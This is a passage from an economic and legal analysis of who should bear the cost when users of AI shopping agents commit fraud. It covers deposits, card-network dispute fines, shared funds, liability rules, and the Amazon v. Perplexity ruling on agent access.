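Even when a site can recognize individual users, those it has never seen still share a reputation, because the site knows nothing about them. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a month from a provider's agents, and three are fraudulent. That fraud rate, 1 in 3,333, is below the shop's limit of 1 in 2,500, so the shop admits everyone. Then the provider starts sending an identifier for each user. The shop finds that 3,000 visits come from customers with clean records, and that all three frauds came from the other 7,000, which are from users it doesn't know. The fraud rate among those 7,000 visits is 1 in 2,333, which is over the limit.

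A shop that can only admit or refuse visitors would now turn away newcomers, whom it used to let in. A shop with a working challenge would give it to newcomers and let its regulars through. In both cases the regulars gain, but how the shop treats a newcomer still depends on how other newcomers behave.

A site also has to trust what the provider says about its users. Browserbase, which rents browsers to companies that run agents, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. A signature can prove that Browserbase made this statement, but not that it is true. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same point about the whole effort to identify agents, which shows a site who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

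A dishonest provider could falsely label new accounts as identity-checked, or give a banned but profitable customer a new identifier. A site can catch this only by comparing the provider's claims with how its users later behave. If "checked" users commit as much fraud as the rest, the site will stop trusting the label, even for the provider's honest customers.

### Small providers and gatekeepers

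A new provider has trouble proving that it is trustworthy. To be 95% confident that a provider's abuse share is below 1 in 2,500, a shop would need to see about 7,500 visits without fraud. A small provider whose agents visit the shop 500 times a month would need 15 months to reach that number. An intermediary that sees visits to many shops could reach it much sooner, so small providers depend more on its judgment than large ones do.

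In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) thinks signatures are the right technology but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get on Cloudflare's list, an agent's operator has to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic. If the traffic drops off, Cloudflare removes the agent until traffic recovers. Nemethi accepts that this keeps the list reliable for paying customers but objects that it puts new and specialized agents at a disadvantage. Another critic, who writes as positiveblue, calls the program a vendor's approval system rather than an internet protocol, according to Feedbagel's *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*.

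The gatekeeping comes from the list, since anyone can check a signature against the provider's published key without asking Cloudflare. But few site owners will do so when their intermediary does it for them, and most people keep default settings. Cloudflare's September decision to block agents on pages with ads also covered existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings, according to TinyFish's *The counterparty reflex*. Each owner can reverse the block, but one company's choice closed those pages to agents across many sites at once.

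Nemethi recommends a neutral directory of agents that no single company controls, and standard ways for an agent to accept a site's terms and show a receipt. Cloudflare's April post also says that no single gatekeeper should decide who takes part, but it concedes that Privacy Pass puts new issuers at a disadvantage. Because a site can't link a token to earlier visits, it can't report back on the quality of an issuer's tokens.

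Cloudflare also warns that a system built to prove one thing about users can grow to demand proof of other things. A token that now proves its holder solved a puzzle could later prove that they own a recent device or have an Apple or Google account, and people without these would lose access. Cloudflare proposes judging any new method by whether anyone in the world could still build their own device and browser and use the web with them. This test rules out a web that admits only approved hardware, but it applies less clearly to one that admits only agents on an approved list, which is what Nemethi worries about.

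### Tracking people across sites

Identifiers that help sites block abusers also make all users easier to track. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries most about identifiers that would let different services connect one person's activities. Her examples include someone looking for a new contract without the current client finding out, and someone managing a medical condition. An agent's instructions can reveal more than a list of visited pages would, such as why a person wants a certain flight and how much they can afford.

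She also points out that a site can often confirm that an agent is authorized to act without knowing who authorized it. A hotel, for example, needs to know that somebody will pay for the room, but not that the same person's agent applied for a job that morning.

Giving a user a different identifier at each site prevents most tracking across sites, though sites can still connect people in other ways, such as by email address. However, a fraudster banned at one shop starts with a clean record at the next, and with 1,000 shops to choose from he can place 1,000 first orders. One identifier for the whole web would stop him after the first report, but it would also let sites share records about everybody else.

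Hashed User IDs also don't hide anything from the company that creates them. Cloudflare computes the IDs on its own machines (Cloudflare, *Follow the thread*, 2026), so it handles usernames at every site that uses them. An AI provider that hosts agents knows even more, because it can see everything those agents do.

The provider can also stop the fraudster without a web-wide identifier, because it knows which account is behind the separate identifier it creates for each shop. The shop reports the order to the provider using only its own identifier for the fraudster. The provider then finds and closes the account, so the fraudster loses his agent at all 1,000 shops. No shop learns his name or can recognize his visits to other shops. This works only if shops report fraud and the provider acts on the reports, even when the account is profitable.

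## Deciding who pays for misuse

When a shop reports a fraudulent order and the provider closes the account behind it, the shop has still lost $50. Who bears that loss affects how much fraud happens next year, because people work harder to prevent losses they pay for themselves.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, and in one year a few of them place 20,000 orders with stolen cards, each costing a shop $50. The damage is $1m, and there are five places to put it:

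| Who pays | Who then has reason to take care | What it costs to run | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site | Sites | Almost nothing | The abuser and the provider |
| All users, through prices | No user | Very little | The abuser, who pays the same as everyone else |
| The provider | The provider, while sites can relax | Checking the sites' claims | The abuser, and anyone running an agent without a provider |
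| The abuser | The abuser | Identifying him, holding deposits, hearing appeals | Abusers whom nobody catches |
| A shared fund or insurer | Anyone whose premium rises after a claim | Setting premiums and checking claims | Anyone whose premium ignores their record |

At present the site usually pays for misuse, as Cloudflare complains in its position paper. This arrangement costs nothing to run and gives sites good reason to be careful. But a site's cheapest precaution is often to block the provider entirely, which hurts the provider's honest users.

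If all users pay, the $1m adds $1 to each user's yearly bill. Few people would notice, and the shops would get their money back, but the charge wouldn't deter anyone from stealing, because users pay it whether or not they steal.

Mastercard charges whole classes of merchants in a similar way. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) lists Mastercard's fees for merchants it considers high-risk: $1,000 a year, 2 cents per transaction and 0.10% of sales. A merchant in that class with 50,000 sales of $40 would pay $4,000 a year even if no customer ever complained.

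If the provider has to repay the shops, it has a reason to prevent the fraud. In the earlier monitoring example, a provider that had to cover the sites' losses too would have hired the investigators. Providers may pass the cost on to their users, but a careless provider would have to raise prices more than a careful one and might lose customers.

If a provider always repays shops for their losses, they have less reason to question a suspicious order, and some might blame agents for losses that agents didn't cause. The provider could limit both problems by repaying only part of each loss. If the abuser runs a freely downloadable model on his own computer, there is no provider to repay the shop.

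### Deposits

A deposit makes abusers pay without anyone having to track them down or sue them. Users give the provider money when they open an account and get it back when they close it, unless the provider finds that they have abused a site.

Suppose a thief can resell $50 worth of stolen goods for $20, and the provider catches him half the time. He keeps the $20 even if the provider catches him, so a deposit of D dollars costs him 0.5D on average. He breaks even when

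0.5D = $20, or D = $40

and a larger deposit makes the fraud a losing bet. If he instead keeps ordering until the provider catches him, he places two orders on average, makes $40 and then loses the deposit, so the break-even point is the same.

The required deposit is the abuser's gain divided by the chance of catching him. If each order brought a thief $20, a provider that caught 1 thief in 10 would need a $200 deposit. If each order brought $400, a provider that caught half of the thieves would need $800, which is more than most honest people would leave with a company so that an agent could book their flights.

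Deposits also cost honest users money. If the provider wrongly keeps 0.5% of honest users' $40 deposits, each honest user loses $0.20 on average. Among a million users, that means about 5,000 innocent people losing $40 each. Tying up the money costs more on average, since $40 would earn its owner $2 in a year at 5% interest.

The deposit also shuts out people who don't have $40 to spare. If that were 2% of users, the provider would turn away 20,000 people to deter the 1,000 abusers in the earlier example. Asking for deposits only from the 50,000 newest accounts, which include 800 of those abusers, would turn away about 1,000 people. The provider could return the money after a few months without complaints, but the wait has to be long enough for disputed charges to come in.

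A card thief will try to pay the deposit with a stolen card. When the real cardholder disputes the charge, the provider has to return the money, and the thief has lost nothing. The provider would have to require a payment that can't be reversed, such as a bank transfer, which excludes a larger number of honest people. And if the thief has hijacked someone else's account, the victim loses the deposit.

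### Why bonded email did not spread

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed a deposit for email called an "attention bond". Anyone who wants to write to a stranger has to put up a sum that the stranger has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the money or releases it. People who already know each other don't need a bond.

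The bond puts the cost of sorting good mail from bad on the sender, who is best placed to do it because they know what is in a message before anyone else does. A tax on email would charge every sender the same amount per message, but with a bond, a sender's average cost is the size of the bond times the chance of losing it. With a $1 bond, an old friend whose recipients keep it 2% of the time pays 2 cents a message on average, and a spammer who loses it 90% of the time pays 90 cents.

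In the model of Loder and colleagues, the bond can do better than a perfect spam filter, because a filter blocks every message that the recipient would rather not read, including those worth far more to the sender than the trouble they cause. But the recipient gains from setting the bond too high. Suppose a message is worth between nothing and $1 to its sender, with every value equally likely, sending is free, and reading it costs the recipient 10 cents more than it is worth to her on average. Under their formulas, a 10-cent bond is best for the two of them together, and 90% of the messages still go out. If the recipient always keeps the bond, she earns most by setting it at 55 cents, and only 45% go out. A shop that kept the deposits of abusive agent users would face the same temptation, so somebody else should set the amount and decide who forfeits it.

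The large email companies AOL and Yahoo preferred to sell access, and in 2006 they were planning to charge bulk senders a premium for direct delivery to inboxes. Van Alstyne said in BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks* that this would reduce fraudulent mail but would probably increase unsolicited advertising. Once advertisers have paid the premium, annoying recipients costs them nothing more.

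John Levine, who writes the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, argued in *Attention Bonds* (2008) that spammers would send fake payments from fake banks, or trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds. Settling the payments would also require an enormous new system. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and Levine estimated that putting a bond on one message in a hundred would mean roughly a thousand times as many. He also argued that people in poor countries, many without bank accounts, would lose email. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, raised the problem of hijacked computers, whose owners would presumably lose the bonds on mail they didn't send.

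Levine also pointed out that bonds need a reliable way to prove who sent a message, and that anyone with such a method could fight spam more directly by tracking senders' reputations. Email services have since largely done that, using signed domains and complaint rates.

An AI provider would not have to settle so many payments, because it already bills its customers and would need one deposit per account rather than one per message. It would still have to deal with fraud, hijacked accounts and people who can't afford a deposit.

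### How card networks charge for disputes

Visa and Mastercard have the most developed system of fines for this kind of problem. Shops take cards through payment firms called acquirers, which resemble AI providers in that they have many customers, some of whom cause losses to strangers. The card networks monitor both the acquirers and the shops.

Visa (2025) adds up the month's fraud reports and disputes on purchases made without the physical card and divides the total by the number of completed sales. Its fact sheet gives the limits but not the fees. The payment firm Checkout.com lists those in *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*. JPMorgan Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists Mastercard's fines, and Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Threshold* gives the same schedule.

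| Who is over the limit | Limit | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firm, Visa | 0.5% | $4 per dispute or fraud report |
| Payment firm, Visa, higher level | 0.7% | $8 each, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, Visa | 1.5% | $8 per dispute or fraud report |
| Merchant, Mastercard | 1.5% and 100 chargebacks | $1,000 in the second month, rising to $100,000 a month from the nineteenth |
| Merchant, Mastercard, higher level | 3% and 300 chargebacks | $1,000 in the second month, rising to $200,000 a month from the nineteenth |

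Visa's merchant limit was 2.2% in most regions until April 1, 2026. This limit applies only if the shop's payment firm is under its own limits. In most regions, Visa's limits also apply only to months with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes. A shop there with 2,000 sales and 200 disputes is therefore too small for Visa's merchant fine, even though 10% of its sales were disputed.

The fines also jump at the limit. A shop with 100,000 card sales and 1,499 disputes in a month owes Visa nothing, but one more dispute takes it to 1.5%, and it then owes $8 for each of the 1,500 disputes, or $12,000. A shop far below the limit has little reason to improve, while one close to it has a strong reason to refuse any visitor who might push it over, so the fines make shops warier of AI agents. Mastercard charges nothing for the first month over its limit, but its fines then grow, and the count starts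 again only after three months in a row under the limit.

Visa charges its fees to the payment firm, which may pass them on to the merchants responsible, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. The firm can identify those merchants and drop them. An AI provider's contracts could similarly let it charge business customers whose agents keep drawing disputes. That wouldn't work with card thieves, because they won't pay.

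Mastercard also makes it harder for an expelled merchant to start over. Its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires a payment firm that drops a merchant for certain kinds of suspicious activity to add the merchant to a shared database within five days, so that other firms can turn the merchant away. AI providers, by contrast, exchange warnings about abusers voluntarily.

Some small shops share one merchant number, much as AI users share a provider's name. Suppose one shop has 300 chargebacks on 5,000 sales, a rate of 6%, and the others together have 200 on 95,000. The shared number then has 500 chargebacks on 100,000 sales, or 0.5%, so Mastercard doesn't notice the problem. From April 1, 2027, Mastercard will monitor each shop separately, according to Checkout.com's notice *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026). ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant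 Portfolios* explains that this works only where the payment firm includes an identifier for the individual shop. The shop with the 6% rate would then face the higher fines, and the others would not.

ChargebackHelp, which sells tools for avoiding these fines, also reports that Mastercard will lower its 1.5% limit in steps from 2029, reaching 0.9% by 2031, and leave the 3% limit unchanged.

None of these documents shows how much fraud the fines have prevented. Visa and Mastercard can impose them because few online shops or payment firms could do without the two networks. Nobody has that kind of power over AI providers. An intermediary like Cloudflare comes closest, because it can drop a provider from its list of verified agents.

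### Paying for each visit

Cloudflare wants agents to pay for what they read. Under x402, an open standard, an agent can pay a site directly from a budget its user has set, and Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway lets site owners set up the charges. One of Cloudflare's examples is a recipe site that earns a fraction of a cent each time an agent fetches a page.

One nonprofit blocks visitors who exceed its limits but lets them pay to get back in, and uses the money to cover the extra load on its servers. The price is close to the harm, because copying thousands of pages does damage in proportion to the number of pages. The price would not reflect the harm from fraud, because a thief with a stolen card would pay the same fraction of a cent as an honest shopper.

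A charge per visit could still persuade a shop to admit a provider it would otherwise refuse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a provider's visits costs the shop $50 in fraud, and each of the others earns it 2 cents. The fraud costs an average of 5 cents per visit, so the shop loses about 3 cents per visit overall. If it charged slightly more than 3 cents, it would be better off admitting all the visits, and a user who valued a visit at 50 cents would gladly pay. But honest users would be paying for the thief's goods, just as they would with the $1 surcharge, and the charge would give the thief no added reason to stop. Many shops would also hesitate to charge people for looking at their prices.

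### How the shape of a fee affects conduct

A provider's fees might also affect how its customers behave. In *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms* (2020), Winfree and McCluskey, the economists who studied Washington apples, asked how an online marketplace should charge sellers who share its name. Their 2017 draft, *Collective Reputation in Online Platforms and Private Quality Standards*, gives the details.

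Each of N sellers chooses a quality k, which costs k² per item. Buyers judge a seller partly by its own quality, with weight γ, and partly by the average of the whole marketplace, with weight 1 − γ. If θ measures how much buyers will pay for a better reputation, the best quality for society is θ/2. When the marketplace charges a fixed fee or a set amount per item, each seller chooses

k = (θ/2)(γ + (1 − γ)/N)

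When the platform takes a share φ of the seller's revenue, the seller chooses (1 − φ) times the quality it would choose if the platform took nothing, because the seller pays the whole cost of better goods but keeps only part of the higher price they bring.

The draft's example has ten sellers, and the best quality is 5. The percentage is whatever earns the marketplace the most, between 39% and 88% of sales.

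| Weight on the seller's own record (γ) | Quality with a fixed or per-item fee | Quality with a percentage fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.04 |

These percentages are much higher than most marketplaces charge. A 15% commission would lower quality by 15%. In this example, traceability matters more than the type of fee, since quality under a fixed fee is ten times higher when buyers judge each seller entirely on its own record.

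Winfree and McCluskey therefore recommend fixed or per-item fees where the shared name is the main worry, and percentage fees only where buyers don't care about quality. However, fixed fees can drive sellers out. In the example, the marketplace earns the most by charging so much that only one seller stays, which protects the shared name but leaves buyers facing a monopoly.

*Platform Pricing Structure and Moral Hazard* (Roger and Vasconcelos, 2013) finds that a marketplace that charges only for transactions can't fully prevent sellers' misconduct from damaging its reputation, but one that also charges for registration can.

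The analogy with AI providers doesn't hold for ordinary users, who have nothing to sell, so a percentage fee can't weaken their incentive to protect the provider's reputation. The result applies better to businesses that run shopping services on a provider's agents. If the provider took a share of such a business's revenue, the business would have less reason to spend money on screening its customers.

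For ordinary users, the amount they have paid in advance matters more. A person who prepays $240 for a year and loses the account after one month forfeits $220, unless the provider's terms require a refund. Someone who pays $20 a month forfeits at most $20, and someone who pays after each task forfeits nothing. An annual plan works somewhat like a deposit, with the same weaknesses, since a thief can buy one with a stolen card and many honest people can't afford it.

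### Shared funds and insurance

Mastercard passes some of its fines on to the banks that issue cards. If a merchant has been over the limit for at least four months and is at the higher level, its payment firm owes $5 for each chargeback above 300, or $1,000 for 500 chargebacks. Mastercard divides the money among the issuing banks according to how many chargebacks each processed. The payments cover only the cost of handling chargebacks, not the stolen money, although a separate program lets banks recover part of their fraud losses at merchants that Mastercard has judged "questionable." These payments show that a network can collect from one company and compensate many others, although they differ from insurance because the money comes from offenders.

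AI providers could set up a fund that repays shops for fraud by their users. If it covered 80% of each loss, a fraudulent order would cost the shop $10 instead of $50, and the shop could tolerate about 1 fraudulent order in 500 instead of 1 in 2,500. The remaining $10 loss would still give the shop a reason to keep checking orders.

The fund gives providers more reason to prevent misuse if it charges each one for its own users' claims than if it splits all claims equally. Suppose four providers split $4m of claims equally, and one of them spends more on monitoring, which cuts the claims against its own users by $400,000. Its payment to the fund falls by only $100,000, and the other three providers share the rest of the saving. If each provider paid for its own users' claims, its payment would fall by the whole $400,000. An insurer could get close to this by basing each provider's premium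 on its past claims, though it would have to guess at first with a new provider and would probably charge it more.

The fund would also need proof that a provider's agent placed the order, or it would pay for card fraud that had nothing to do with agents. A signed request would help to prove this. If a thief uses an agent that passes as an ordinary browser, the shop can't show which provider should pay and has to bear the loss itself. A fund would therefore give shops another reason to prefer agents that identify themselves.

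## Deciding who is legally responsible

A provider can choose whether to join a fund like that, but a court or legislature can make it pay even if it doesn't join. Economists of law often assign liability to the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. They disagree about when that party is the company whose service the wrongdoer used.

Suppose a man opens an account with an AI provider under a false name and has his agent place 20 orders a day with stolen cards for ten days. The 200 orders go to 40 shops, which lose $50 on each order, or $10,000 in all. At the end of the third day, one shop emails the provider about a suspicious order, but nobody reads the email. The man owes the shops this money, but they don't know who he is.

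### The case for suing the provider

Law professors Lichtman and Posner argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004) that companies that connect people to the internet should bear some legal responsibility for subscribers who spread viruses and other malicious code.

Their reasoning starts with a driver who makes deliveries for a retailer. If the driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for an accident, and he and the retailer can bargain easily, it hardly matters which of them the law makes liable. If a $20 brake check prevents $50 of expected accident costs, the retailer will do the check when it is liable, and when the driver is liable he will insist on the check or demand higher wages for the risk. But if the driver has no money, or nobody saw who was driving, the retailer can leave the liability with him and skip the check.

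The shops can't hold the card thief responsible if nobody knows who the thief is. They also can't easily bargain with the AI provider beforehand, since ten providers and a million shops would need ten million contracts.

Lichtman and Posner then ask whether the other party can prevent the harm. An employer can screen and supervise its drivers, so it makes sense to hold the employer liable for their accidents at work, but not for their bar fights at night. An internet company can notice when a subscriber's traffic suddenly changes, as a bank notices unusual purchases on a card. They admit that they know little about the technology and would let the companies choose their own precautions.

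An AI provider has more control than an internet company, because its model reads each page and picks each click. In the example, the provider could have noticed one account using 200 different cards, while each shop saw about five orders under different names. The provider is probably the least-cost avoider in that case. But a thief who uses one stolen card once looks like any other customer to the provider, while the shop can ask the cardholder's bank to confirm the purchase.

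Lichtman and Posner want courts to be skeptical of companies that arrange not to have control. Their example is a taxi firm that puts each cab in a separate company. An AI provider that deleted its logs to avoid learning about fraud would deserve the same skepticism.

Liability can also make a risky service more expensive, even if its owner can do nothing more to prevent harm. A provider that lets anyone sign up anonymously would have to charge more than one that checks its customers, so some customers would switch. Lichtman and Posner doubt that this alone would justify liability, because new subscribers also benefit merchants and friends in ways the internet company can't charge for.

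### Objections

Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, feared that companies held liable for their customers' actions would drop too many customers, because the companies don't receive the full value of what their customers do online. The same could happen with AI providers. Suppose 100 people sign up with prepaid cards, one of them will cost shops $1,000, and the provider earns $6 a year from each. If the provider has to repay the shops, it loses $400 on the group and does better to refuse them all. If the service is worth $50 a year more than its price to each of the 99 honest customers, they lose $4,950 in total when the provider refuses them to avoid a $1,000 bill.

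Lichtman and Posner reply that the company can raise its prices. In this example, charging each person in the group slightly more than $4 extra would cover the loss, and the honest customers would still benefit. They would keep the liability and subsidize internet access to protect the benefits that subscribers bring to others. They point out that restaurants also bring customers to neighboring businesses but must still follow the health code. A provider that sells everyone the same plan may still find it easier to refuse a group than to charge it more.

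A better argument for holding providers liable is that leaving them free of liability also excludes people. A liable company mostly turns away people who look risky, while a virus outbreak slows connections for everyone, including careful users. Shops that refuse a whole provider affect people more like the outbreak does, because they shut out its honest users too.

Liability also encourages surveillance. Lichtman and Posner suggest that internet companies could record the size and timing of messages but not their content, and release the records only to law enforcement. But they would not make telephone companies liable for crank calls, partly because of privacy and partly because the companies might interfere with legitimate calls. An AI provider could catch the man in the example by checking the number of cards on each account, without reading anyone's email. A law that specified this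 precaution would intrude less than one that left the provider to guess how much monitoring a court would expect.

Small providers would find liability harder to bear. If 1 user in 10,000 commits a $10,000 fraud each year, the cost averages $1 per user. A provider with a million users would pay for about 100 frauds a year and could plan for them. One with 2,000 users would have nearly a 1 in 5 chance of at least one such bill a year, and if it made a yearly profit of $10 per user, a single bill would take half of that profit. Insurance could spread the risk, but an uninsured provider with few assets might close and leave the shops unpaid. Lichtman and Posner assume that the company they want to make liable can pay.

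Shops might also become careless if somebody else covered their losses. Lichtman and Posner compare shops to pedestrians, who can avoid some accidents by looking before they cross. The law can reduce a careless pedestrian's damages without excusing the driver. A court could likewise make a shop bear part of its loss if it skipped its usual check on a large order from a new customer.

### Four rules for the 200 orders

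A legislature could choose among four rules, or leave the loss with the shops. The figures below depend on the assumptions in the first two columns.

| Rule | What the provider owes | Provider pays | Shops lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $0 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | All losses its users cause | $10,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, with a required limit of 5 orders a day per new account | Losses the limit would have prevented | $7,500 | $2,500 |
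| Safe harbor, with one day to act on a complaint | Losses after the deadline | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Contracts with a few large shops that received half the orders | 80% of those shops' losses | $4,000 | $6,000 |

Under strict liability, the provider pays even if it did everything it reasonably could. It would therefore take every precaution that saves more than it costs, and it might refuse the customers it finds hardest to check. Shops would worry less about suspicious orders. This rule would be the simplest for courts to apply, since they wouldn't have to decide how careful the provider was.

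Under negligence, a provider pays damages only if it was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In the earlier monitoring example, the $2m software lowers sites' expected losses by $3m a year, so a provider that doesn't buy it is careless. The investigators also cost $2m, but they save the sites and the provider $1.2m each. A court would therefore find the provider careless for not hiring them only if it counted the provider's savings as well as the sites'. Under strict liability, the provider would hire them without a court having to do this calculation.

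With a defined standard, such as the limit of five orders a day, providers know in advance what they have to do. Shops would stay careful, because they bear the losses that remain when a provider follows the standard. But thieves also know what to avoid. The man could open four accounts and place five orders a day from each, and the shops would lose the whole $10,000 although the provider had complied. The limit could also get in the way of honest users, such as an assistant who buys supplies for an office and might reach it every morning.

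A safe harbor protects a provider from liability if it acts promptly on complaints. After this case, the provider would assign somebody to read its email, but it would have little reason to look for fraud that nobody had reported. It might also close accounts without investigating, because if a review takes 15 minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, it costs $15, and the provider earns only $6 a year from the account. A shop's competitor could exploit this by sending false complaints about the shop's buying agents. American copyright law, which has a safe harbor of this kind, lets users object to a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false complaints.

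Shops would also have to send complaints. The shop that complained on the third day had already lost its goods, so a prompt response would have mostly helped other shops. A rule that repaid the first shop to report an abuser would make reports more likely. In this case, repaying that shop $50 could have prevented $6,000 of losses.

Contracts let the provider and a shop choose their own terms, including how much proof a claim requires. A large retailer can refuse the provider's agents until the provider promises repayment, but a small shop probably can't even get a reply. The provider would monitor orders more closely at shops with contracts, so thieves might move to shops without them.

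### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have said little about who is legally responsible for what an AI agent does. The leading case, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), concerns a site that wanted to keep an agent out, and it didn't involve stolen cards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on Comet, a browser with an AI assistant. The assistant takes screenshots of the pages a user visits and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

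Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Perplexity could have identified the assistant in the User-Agent line, which would have let Amazon block it, but decided not to. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4.

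The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the judges had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's saved address. Amazon replied that the assistant works autonomously and takes directions from Perplexity's servers. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers.

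The court also had a reason to read the CFAA narrowly. It is mainly a criminal statute, so judges resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had broken it, Comet's users might have been accomplices, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalize people for shopping this way.

The decision may not protect providers that host their agents. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas a hosted agent's requests go directly from the provider's machines to the site. A court could still treat the user as the one who accesses the site, but it couldn't base that on the provider's servers never having contacted the site. The judges limited their ruling to the record before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for wrongful harm).

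Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents before this ruling. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) concludes that the ruling may give developers some protection. The ruling gives them no defense against a shop that says a provider was careless with a fraudster.

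Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The appeals court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It had said that its decision didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms, and Amazon then turned to contract law. On the evening of September 20, Amazon began using a popup to block Meta's Muse and tell shoppers that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

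### Terms of service and indemnities

A site's terms are a contract with its users, and they help the site most against people who have accounts. Pattison and colleagues describe two earlier disputes over scraping. In one, between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, a court upheld a site's right to ban automated access in its terms. In the other, Meta's case against Bright Data, a court allowed scraping by visitors who weren't logged in. A breach-of-contract claim doesn't help the shops against the man with the stolen cards, because they still can't find him.

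A provider's terms can include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the provider's costs if a third party sues over what the customer did. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required this of businesses and organizations but not of individuals. An indemnity reimburses the provider, not the shops. If a court ordered the provider to pay the shops $10,000, the provider could try to recover it from a business customer that had screened its own users badly, but it couldn't recover anything from a thief who had signed up under a false name. The business customer would probably be more careful next time.

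Disputes also arise when an honest customer's agent buys the wrong thing. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge, but the page didn't mention tax. If an agent books a room there and the bill exceeds the customer's budget, the only record of what the page showed may be the agent's own. New payment protocols produce signed records of what the customer authorized and what was in the cart, but don't record why the agent chose those items. Providers and merchants could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance on what records to keep.

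### Other laws in force

Federal law gives the shops in the example no clear claim against the provider. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online*, which legal scholars Perry and Zarsky discuss, a court protected a message board's operator from a claim over an anonymous user's defamatory posts, even though the operator had learned of them. An AI provider might try the same defense, but it looks weak against a claim about fraudulent orders, because the shops aren't complaining about anything the provider published, and the provider's own model filled in the forms.

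The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 contains a safe harbor that covers only copyright. Lichtman and Posner explain that it protects services that didn't know of an infringement, didn't profit directly from it, and quickly disabled access to the material.

An old property claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with somebody's belongings, including servers. In a 2000 case that Pattison and colleagues describe, eBay won a court order against a company whose crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But California's highest court later rejected Intel's claim against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because he hadn't damaged or impaired its servers. A site might use this doctrine against a user whose agents overload its servers by copying its whole catalog, but it probably couldn't do so over the 200 orders, which wouldn't slow anything down.

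The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include false claims about safeguards. Only the Commission can enforce the Act, so the shops couldn't sue under it.

Some state laws limit the excuses companies and users can make. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The provider could still argue that it took reasonable care. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal, so a customer can't cancel a purchase just because an agent made it.

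The EU's new Product Liability Directive is a strict liability rule that covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It wouldn't help the shops, because it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not businesses for lost sales or unpaid goods.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that store information for users aren't liable for illegal material if they don't know about it and remove it promptly once they do, and governments may not require them to monitor everything. Lawmakers wrote this protection with web hosts and social networks in mind, and an AI agent filling in an order form may not count as storing information. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's fault had caused a harm, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

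### Proposals

Several writers have proposed reforms to Section 230 that lawmakers could adapt to agents. *Regulating Cyberbullies Through Notice-Based Liability* (2007) proposed extending copyright's notice-and-takedown system to certain other wrongs, mainly to help victims of online harassment. An article in American Affairs goes further and proposes that Congress restore a duty of reasonable care for platforms that carry users' content. Under that proposal, companies that negligently, recklessly or knowingly facilitate harm could be liable even if nobody had complained.

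Pattison and colleagues propose a law that would protect authorized agents' access. Such a law would also need to specify who pays when one of those agents commits fraud.

### Effects on shared reputation

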